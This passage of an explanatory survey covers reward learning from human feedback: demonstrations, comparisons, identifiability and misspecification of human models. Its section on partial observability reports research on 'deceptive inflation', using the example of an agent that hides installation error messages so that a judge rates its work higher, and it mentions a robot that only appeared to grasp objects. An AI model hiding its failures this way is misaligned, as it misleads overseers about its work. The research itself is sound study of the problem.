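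Other signals do not fit naturally into the framework. In *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) point out that a single choice cannot express a ranking or show that a demonstration is an example of what to avoid. They also find the framework hard to apply to demonstrations, because the denominator covers all possible behaviour. Their alternative uses only trajectories in the program's data. It ranks good demonstrations highest, then the agent's own attempts, then failed demonstrations. It then treats each trajectory as the person's choice from a set containing that trajectory and everything ranked lower.

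Conference reviewers raised related doubts about the 2020 paper by Jeon and colleagues. One wrote that the best formalisms work like a periodic table, whose gaps point to new discoveries, and that this one had revealed no new method. That reviewer recommended acceptance after the researchers added experiments on choosing between types of feedback. Another reviewer asked how well the Boltzmann rule fits real people, since every inference in the framework depends on it.

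### The methods side by side

The shared formula also leaves out practical differences in how hard each type of feedback is to give. A third reviewer noted, for example, that driving is easier to demonstrate than to judge. The table compares the main methods in their original form.

| Method | What the person must be able to do | What the machine must know | Keeps uncertainty about the reward? | When feedback comes |
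|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell (2000) | Do the task optimally | Transition probabilities | No | Before learning |
| Abbeel and Ng (2004) | Do the task as well as the machine should | Features, and a model of the environment | No | Before |
| Bayesian IRL (2007) | Do the task fairly well | Transition probabilities, a prior and β | Yes | Before |
| Maximum entropy IRL (2008) | Do the task fairly well | Features and transition probabilities | No | Before |
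| TAMER (2009) | Judge actions as they happen | Features, and how fast trainers react | No | During |
| Cooperative IRL (2016) | Act alongside the robot, ideally as a teacher | Transition probabilities, the possible rewards and how people act on them | Yes | During |
| Inverse reward design (2017) | Write a reward that works in training | Features and the training environment | Yes | Before |
| Comparisons of clips (2017) | Recognise the better of two clips | Very little; it learns from experience | Only to choose questions | During |
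| Active comparisons (2017) | Recognise the better of two trajectories | Features and a model of the environment | Yes | During |
| InstructGPT (2022) | Write and rank answers | A language model's earlier training | No | Mostly before |
| Shah and colleagues | Nothing beyond living in the environment | Features, transition probabilities and how long the person has acted | No | Before |

All four methods that plan or ask questions using a full posterior over rewards were first applied to small problems, while the two that learned from pixels or free text used a single estimate of the reward. Feedback during learning can correct behaviour that nobody foresaw, as in Pong, but a person has to be available throughout training.

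### Which signal to ask for first

If every signal is a choice with a known probability, a robot can calculate which type of question it should learn most from. Jeon and colleagues propose comparing the types by information gain, minus a penalty for the person's time if necessary. Bıyık and colleagues used information gain to choose among comparisons.

The researchers tested a simpler rule in eight grid worlds of 25 × 25 cells, four for learning and four for testing. The reward was a weighted sum of each cell's red, green and blue values. At each of ten steps, the program asked for a demonstration or a comparison, whichever should leave the smaller set of possible rewards. The simulated person never made mistakes, and they averaged the results over 50 true rewards.

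Demonstrations were most informative at first but soon had little to add. Comparisons gave less information per question but eventually narrowed down the possible rewards further. A program that could use both lost less reward in the end than one that used only demonstrations, and needed fewer questions than one that used only comparisons. The rule treated the two slightly differently, using the average result for demonstrations and the worst case for comparisons. Even so, the experiment supports the order Ibarz and colleagues had chosen by hand for the Atari games.

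The rug example shows that demonstrations can lack information the robot needs. Suppose the robot moves to a room where the rug covers every route to the goal. It now needs to know whether reaching the goal is worth crossing the rug. Demonstrations from the first room don't show this, because a careful person who likes the goal and dislikes the rug will always go around, whatever the sizes of the two weights. The robot can find out by asking her to compare crossing the rug with staying put, even though she would prefer going around to either.

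Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove a general version of this. With unlimited feedback from a person who never errs, comparisons leave a smaller set of possible rewards than demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops. A comparison can involve any two trajectories, while a demonstration is only known to be better than the alternatives from the same starting point. In their example, with only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations left the smallest set and emergency stops left the largest.

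However, the ranking depends on which questions the robot asks. In a grid world with lava, Larian and colleagues picked the feedback at random and found that emergency stops led to better behaviour than comparisons. Avoiding lava mattered most in that world, and people stop a robot when it is about to enter lava, while two random trajectories rarely differ in how much lava they touch. When an algorithm chose the environments first and then the feedback within them, every type of feedback led to almost no loss in new environments. That algorithm acts as a teacher who already knows the true reward, so the result shows how informative well-chosen environments and feedback can be, but a robot that does not know the reward could not choose them in the same way.

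Demonstrations may be the best signal to collect first, but training on them first may not work best. *Residual Reward Models* describes a robot arm learning to press a button. When the researchers trained a neural reward model on demonstrations and then fine-tuned it on comparisons, the arm's success rate levelled off at 20%. When they kept the reward learned from demonstrations fixed and used comparisons to learn a correction to it, the success rate reached 100%. They attribute the lower rate to the abrupt change of loss function between the two training stages. Brown and colleagues also found that training on both signals together worked better than training on them in sequence when feedback was limited.

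### Mixing more than two signals

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tested a wider mixture of feedback in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. They simulated six types in ten environments, mostly walking robots and motorway driving. The types included ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections, as well as *descriptions*, each of which scores a whole group of similar states and actions. Descriptions generally worked best, but demonstrations did better for a swimming robot. Each reward model learned from about 10,000 pieces of one type of feedback, so the comparison did not account for how long a person would need to supply each type.

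*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) combines demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops in one posterior over rewards. Each type of feedback has its own probability model, and not all of these models describe a choice between trajectories. For example, the chance of a stop at each moment rises as the agent's mistakes accumulate, so the timing of a stop is also evidence about the reward. A neural network estimates the mean and variance of the reward for each state and action. On grid worlds, this method worked at least as well as sampling from the posterior and took about a thirtieth of the computing time.

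Maps of the inferred rewards show what each type of feedback misses. Demonstrations produced confident estimates along the expert's path and uncertain ones elsewhere. Comparisons gave information about a wider area, but sometimes led the program to assign high rewards to places simply because the agent often passed through them. Ratings identified the goal but little around it. Stops identified the dangerous areas but showed very little about where to go. Using all four types together, the program closely recovered the true reward.

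Combining all four types of feedback gave the best or nearly the best behaviour in four of six environments. In a simulated moon landing, demonstrations alone did better, scoring 115.7, where 100 matches training on the true reward. The mixtures also contained more feedback in total. When Baur and colleagues held the total constant, mixtures still matched or beat the best single type on the control tasks, but on the grids, using only one informative type was often better.

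Mixing types of feedback also protected against bad data. When the researchers corrupted the comparisons, the ratings or the stops, the combined method kept at least 90% of its performance, while methods that used only the corrupted type sometimes kept as little as 10%. But corrupted demonstrations cut the combined method's performance to between 38% and 50%. One demonstration contains many choices, so if the learning program overestimates how carefully the demonstrator chose, it draws many wrong conclusions. All the feedback in this study, as in those of Metz, Brown and Larian, came from programs, whose errors follow rules that the researchers wrote.

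*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) combines signals without the Boltzmann rule. Each piece of feedback defines the set of rewards compatible with it, and the robot keeps the rewards that belong to every set. This method doesn't require an estimate of β, but if the sets allow for no errors, one wrong answer can permanently exclude the true reward. The sets can also be uninformative. In the rug example, the comparison, the demonstration and the proxy reward are each at least tied for best under all three candidates, so if ties count as compatible, the robot would still have all three. The Boltzmann rule favours H1 because the probability it gives a choice depends on how many other options would have been just as good.

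Researchers keep finding new signals to add. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), a person corrects a robot by rearranging the scene instead of pushing the robot's arm. To interpret this as a reward-rational choice, a modeller would have to decide which rearrangements the person considered and what each one implies about how the robot should move.

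## What human data leave undetermined

A robot that watched a person forever and never miscalculated could still infer the wrong reward. One possible reason is *partial identifiability*, which means that several rewards fit everything she does. The other is *misspecification*, which means that the robot is wrong about how her behaviour follows from what she wants. New kinds of evidence can rule out some of the rewards that fit, but if the robot misreads the evidence, more of it only makes the robot more confident in a wrong answer.

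### Changes that leave no trace

As the two-state example showed, flawless behaviour reveals which option is better but not by how much. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which rewards fit an expert's behaviour. These are the rewards obtained by choosing any value for each state, then setting the rewards so that the expert's actions achieve those values and all other actions fall short.

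Noisy behaviour reveals more about the reward than error-free behaviour does, because the rate of mistakes depends on the difference in reward between the options. If β is known to be 1, a commuter who takes the road on 73% of evenings shows that its reward is 1 higher than the muddy field's. But two kinds of change to the reward still have no effect on what she does.

The first change, *potential shaping*, assigns a number Φ to each state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step. Without discounting, the additions along a trajectory cancel out except for Φ(end) − Φ(start). The other change, redistribution, applies when an action can have several results. It moves reward from one result to another while keeping the action's average reward the same.

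Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula for all the rewards that fit a person who follows the causal-entropy model:

r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

Here π is the observed policy, s′ is the next state and v can be any function of the state. With 10 states and 4 actions, the reward has 40 numbers. The policy gives only 30 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The 10 that remain free are the values of the states, so we cannot use the behaviour to separate how much the person likes a step from how much she likes where it leads.

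The table lists what each type of human data leaves undetermined, according to Skalse and colleagues, even when the data are unlimited and the model of the human is correct. It does not cover steps that can never happen.

| Evidence | Changes to the reward that it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| All the actions of an optimal expert | Anything that keeps the same actions optimal |
| How often a noisy expert takes each action | Potential shaping and redistribution |
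| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping, if Φ is the same in every starting state |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | None |
| Comparisons of such clips without errors | Multiplying by a positive number; in some environments, any change that keeps the order and signs of the rewards |

A judge who makes mistakes is more informative than one who doesn't. A perfect judge prefers the better clip every time, whether it is better by 1 or by 100. A Boltzmann judge makes fewer mistakes as the difference grows, so her error rate reveals its size, provided her errors follow the Boltzmann rule exactly.

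### The same walks, different clips

The commuter's walk shows why clips can distinguish between reward functions when whole trajectories can't. Each stage has a reward of −1, and mud subtracts another 2, so the field route totals −4 and the road route −3. If Φ is 5 in the field and 0 everywhere else, the reward for walking into the field becomes 4 instead of −1, and the reward for walking out becomes −8 instead of −3. The totals are still −4 and −3, so the road is still the best route, and a noisy commuter still takes it 73% of the time.

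Next, a judge compares two one-step clips by their summed reward. Both start at the station, but one goes into the field and the other onto the road. Under the original reward, each clip is worth −1, so she picks either with equal probability. Under the altered reward, the field clip is worth 4 and the road clip is worth −1, so she picks the field 99% of the time. The clips end in different places, so the bonus does not cancel.

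The last column of the table is too optimistic for the clips that Christiano's contractors compared in 2017. The two clips in each pair had the same length, so adding a constant to the reward for every step would not have changed which clip had the higher total, and the comparisons could not determine that constant. The constant can matter when the agent's choices affect how long a task lasts. Adding −2 to every step of the commuter's walk brings the road's total to −9 and the field's to −8, which makes the field the better route.

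### Harmless ambiguity and new environments

Ambiguity does no harm if every reward that fits the data leads to the same decision. In most of the cases in the table, any reward that fits is enough to find the best policy in the environment that produced the data. Skalse and colleagues name one exception: errorless comparisons when actions have uncertain results. Suppose the earlier shortcut, clear on half of all days, is worth 2 when clear and −4 when blocked. Its average of −1 is below the ordinary road's 0, so the commuter should avoid it. If the values were 4 and −2, the average would be 1 and she should take it. In both cases, a perfect judge ranks the clear shortcut first, the ordinary road second and the blocked shortcut last, so this ranking can't show whether she should take the shortcut. She could show that by comparing the ordinary road with a shortcut that has an even chance of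 being blocked.

Rewards that fit the same human data can give an action different average values when the environment changes. Suppose a shortcut is clear on half of days, and a commuter's noisy choices reveal that it is worth −1 on average. Rewards of 2 when clear and −4 when blocked fit that average, but so do rewards of −6 when clear and 4 when blocked. If the council then keeps the shortcut clear on 90% of days, its average is 1.4 under the first pair and −5 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when the probabilities of an action's results change, the rewards that fitted the old data can give that action any average in the new environment. The proof needs rewards that depend on an action's result, and it allows rewards that few designers would consider, such as a higher reward for a blocked road than a clear one.

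Observing behaviour in a second environment can also remove the ambiguity. An observer who sees how the commuter chooses before and after the council's work knows both averages, −1 and 1.4, and only the values 2 and −4 produce them. Cao and colleagues prove that, for rewards that depend on the state and action, behaviour under two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities, or in some cases two discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant. With 10 states and 4 actions, this gives 40 equations for 20 unknown values.

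The environments have to differ enough. If the shortcut had been clear on 50% of days and then on 51%, an error of 0.1 in the second average would shift both inferred values by about 5. More types of feedback may help less than more environments, since Skalse and colleagues find that most types leave similar ambiguities within one environment. Some later researchers accept the ambiguity instead. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses least squares to select one of the rewards that fit, and proves how accurately limited data can recover it.

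### Rational or anti-rational

These results all assume that the observer knows how the person turns her reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward R paired with a *planner* that turns rewards into a policy. The observer sees only the policy and has to infer both.

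Suppose the commuter takes the road every evening. She may dislike mud and plan well. Or she may love mud and long for the field, but always choose the worst option by her own standards. The two explanations predict the same action in every situation, so no new environment can separate them. The Boltzmann rule has the same symmetry, because

exp(β × reward) = exp((−β) × (−reward))

Reversing the signs of both a person's β and their reward leaves the probability of every choice unchanged. Researchers who use the rule assume that β is positive, usually without saying so.

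When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Reversing the sign of both takes hardly any extra code, so the anti-rational explanation is about as simple as the rational one.

Other explanations are simpler still. The commuter may want nothing and just follow a fixed list of actions, or she may want only to do, at each moment, exactly what she does. A program for either needs little more than her policy, and no explanation can be much shorter, since every explanation has to reproduce the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that an account of her real wishes and weaknesses would be longer, and they label this a conjecture. A realistic planner would have to include many details of human behavior. In one experiment,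 for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

They also say that their result is "no reason for despair". People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone. A modest assumption is enough to make the anti-rational commuter unlikely. If an observer starts out believing that rational commuters are 99 times as common as anti-rational ones, the odds will still be 99 to 1 after a thousand walks. This conclusion comes entirely from the starting assumption, which few people would dispute. Assumptions that separate a considered preference from a habit or a temptation are much harder to find.

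Evidence about how a person thinks could help with that. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out the odds from the cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confident play that he will win. The program that produces her decision would show which, because it would use the cards in the first case and Bob's behaviour in the second. For a human Alice, though, someone would first have to establish which brain activity represents the cards. Asking her is easier, but then the observer has to assume that she understands her own motives and reports them honestly.

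### Small errors in the human model

Someone building a household robot is more likely to use a nearly correct model of its owner than one that assumes the owner is anti-rational. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked which errors each standard model can tolerate with unlimited data.

The assumption that people act optimally tolerates no error in the model of their behavior. The Boltzmann model used in Bayesian IRL tolerates much more, and can find the right optimal policy for anyone who sometimes takes every action but takes the best ones most often. If the learned reward has to rank all policies correctly, including bad ones, the model tolerates only a wrong value of β, its noise setting. The causal-entropy model likewise tolerates a wrong value for its noise setting. But a wrong β can still cause problems when data are limited or come from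 several sources, because β determines how much weight each piece of evidence gets.

None of the three models tolerates an error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities. The 2022 paper required an exact match between the optimal policies and said that small errors would presumably have small effects. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that small errors can have large effects. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. The distance between the inferred and true rewards can reach 0.5, which they consider very large, however small the error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities. A tiny error in the observed policy can bring the distance close to 1.

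These are worst cases, as two examples show. Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.99 and the true one is 0.98. The observer can't detect potential shaping with 0.99, but for the real person it leaves an extra reward of 0.01 × Φ(next state). If Φ is 1,000 in some state, the extra reward there is 10, which may outweigh everything else she cares about. The result therefore depends on rewards with very large hidden parts. The second example is an error in the observed policy. Suppose a commuter takes the road on 50.5% of evenings, but the observer records 49.5% and infers the opposite preference. Under the distance measure, this is a complete reversal, although she hardly cares which way she goes.

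Skalse and Abate acknowledge that ruling out some rewards in advance might avoid the problem, but the designer must then be sure not to exclude the true one. The discount factor can also matter in ordinary cases. Suppose someone is barely willing to wait 30 days for a better meal. The better meal is worth 1.35 times as much to her as a meal today if her discount factor is 0.99 per day, but 4.7 times as much if it is 0.95. Published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so a designer cannot simply look up the right number.

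### Options the person never considered

A robot can also be wrong about the options a person chose from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping catches her eye. She never notices the cheaper packet next to it, which contains more peanuts. A robot that assumes she compared the two will conclude that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

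The researchers simulated such errors in four grid worlds containing lava and a goal. A simulated person gave the best demonstration available to her, and the robot interpreted it as a choice from a different list of options. The researchers then measured how much reward the robot lost compared with a robot that had the right list.

The median loss was zero in every group of tests, because the error usually did not change what the robot did, but the averages differed greatly. When both lists contained the best demonstration and one list was simply longer, the average effect was a loss of only 0.04 if the robot's list was too short and a gain of 0.04 if it was too long. When the best demonstration was only on the robot's list and the person also had options that the robot had left out, the average loss rose to 2.06 and the largest to 24.7.

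In those cases, the robot can infer the opposite of the truth. Suppose the person can show only two long routes through lava, and she picks the one with slightly less lava. If all the other routes on the robot's list are shorter and touch less lava, her choice is the worst on the list, and the robot concludes that she wants long routes and lava.

Freedman and colleagues suggest giving robots long lists of options, since this makes the worst case less likely. Their own example of a realistic bias shows that this advice has limits. A person told about a "goal" may consider only routes that end there, while the robot considers those routes and one more, which avoids both the goal and the lava. With just that one extra route, the robot still learns a badly wrong reward and loses 0.67.

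### Summed reward or regret

Models of comparisons can be wrong in a similar way. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) questioned the usual assumption that people judge clips by total reward. In one clip they describe, a fast car is heading straight for a brick wall but has not hit it when the clip ends. In another, the driver escapes a likely crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

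Their alternative is *regret*, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible decisions. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V*(start) − (sum of rewards + V*(end))

where V* is the total reward that the best policy would collect from a state onwards. People are then more likely to prefer the clip with less regret, again following the Boltzmann rule. COACH's advantage is a similar idea, but it compares an action with the agent's current policy instead of the best one.

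For the commuter, V* is −3 at the station, −3 in the field and −2 on the road. Stepping into the field has a regret of −3 − (−1 − 3) = 1, and stepping onto the road has a regret of −3 − (−1 − 2) = 0. A judge who compares regret therefore prefers the road clip 73% of the time, while one who compares summed reward has no preference.

Potential shaping changes the summed reward of a clip but not its regret. With the bonus of 5 in the field, V* in the field falls to −8, and the regret of stepping there is −3 − (4 − 8), which is still 1. Comparing clips therefore cannot reveal the bonus if people judge by regret, though it can if they judge by summed reward. However, Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify a reward with the right optimal policies. Comparisons based on summed reward can fail in three cases: when judges make no errors, when the agent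 can affect how long a task lasts, and when each clip is a single step.

The researchers then collected preferences from people who had learned a task in a grid world. Regret predicted these preferences better than summed reward did, and rewards learned with the regret model produced better policies. This is direct evidence against the usual assumption, though it comes from a single small world where actions had predictable results. People can judge by regret only if they can recognise good decisions, which is less likely in an unfamiliar task. The method also has to estimate the best policy's value under each reward it considers, which takes more computation than adding up rewards.

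Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the question is asked. If they are right, the instructions to labellers help determine which model is correct. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, which should have pushed them towards judging by summed reward.

### People who are still learning what they like

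Most methods also assume that the person already knows what she wants. But someone using a film recommender may try several genres before discovering that she enjoys thrillers. Her early choices are experiments, and a model that treats them as preferences will infer her tastes incorrectly.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can learn about the preferences of a person who is still learning what she likes. The observer sees her choices but not how much she enjoyed them. What the observer can learn depends on how she learns.

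Suppose first that all we know is that her average loss from choosing badly shrinks towards zero. The observer can then find out what is best for her by assuming that her latest choice is her favourite. This rule's total loss is at most 1 more than her own. But no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the rewards themselves. Someone who ends up watching only thrillers has shown that she likes them best, but not by how much, or whether she prefers comedies to westerns.

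The observer can do better if she keeps choosing by the Boltzmann rule while her estimates of the rewards become accurate. Suppose that in the long run she watches thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and westerns 10%. With β = 1, thrillers are worth log 2 ≈ 0.69 more to her than comedies, and comedies log 3 ≈ 1.10 more than westerns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that averaging her choices gives increasingly accurate estimates, because her early mistakes make up a shrinking share of the data.

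In both cases the true reward stays the same and she eventually learns it. The theorems do not cover a viewer whose tastes change because of what the recommender shows her.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

A judge may know exactly what she wants but not what the machine did. For example, the evaluators of OpenAI's grasping robot preferred clips in which the hand only appeared to hold the object. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume that a judge who sees only part of a trajectory considers what might have happened and compares clips by their expected reward.

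Suppose an agent installs software and a judge reads its log. A successful installation is worth 6, a failed one is worth −4, and half of all attempts fail. If the log reports every error, the judge correctly values the agent's work at 1 on average. Now suppose the agent suppresses the error messages, so that a failed installation leaves a log reporting neither success nor failure. When the judge sees such a log, she gives success a probability of 80% and values the log at 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 4 = 4. She still values a log that reports success at 6. The agent fails as often as before, but she now values its work at 5 on average, so training on her comparisons would reward it for hiding errors.

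Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. They also describe the opposite problem, *overjustification*, in which an agent wastes effort on making its good work visible. They prove that, under certain conditions, training on comparisons produces one or both, even though the judge makes the best use of what she sees.

The learning program can correct for the judge's partial view if it knows what she saw and what she believed about the rest. In some environments, her answers then determine the total reward of every trajectory up to a constant. In others, some ambiguity remains however many comparisons she makes, because some trajectories of different value always look the same to her. Better evidence, such as a second camera or a full log, can help resolve it.

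### Are preferences the right target?

So far we have assumed that there is a single reward to find. A passenger comparing a fast, risky car journey with a slow, safe one may feel that neither is better, but that they are not equally good. Christiano's system discarded such judgments. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) treat them as evidence that two aims conflict.

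In their model, each trajectory has a separate score for each aim, and the judge can give four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable. The judge is more likely to answer "incomparable" when one trajectory scores higher on some aims and lower on others. For example, if one trajectory is better by 3 on speed and worse by 3 on safety, the judge calls the two incomparable about 94% of the time under simple settings for the model. A single reward that weighted speed and safety equally would treat them as a tie.

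Using this extra information has drawbacks. Drago and colleagues prove that no model of this kind that behaves sensibly in extreme cases has a convex loss function, so training may stop at a solution that is not the best. The method also produces a range of policies, from fast to safe, and somebody still has to choose one.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that preferences represent human values poorly. A preference for one answer over another leaves out the reasons for it, and some values cannot be traded off on a single scale. Theories of rational choice require preferences to be consistent, but consistent preferences can still be cruel. The paper therefore proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles and negotiated by the people affected. For example, a good tutor would not supply finished essays, even if a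 pupil preferred that.

The proposal addresses a problem that better inference cannot solve, because a machine with a perfect estimate of the pupil's preferences would still write the essay. But the machine would have to learn what good tutoring is from written rules, examples or judgements, all of which can be ambiguous or misread. The proposal may also differ less from current practice than it seems to, since InstructGPT's labellers already applied written criteria such as truthfulness and harmlessness rather than simply reporting their own tastes. However, OpenAI's researchers wrote those criteria without negotiating them with the people affected by the model.
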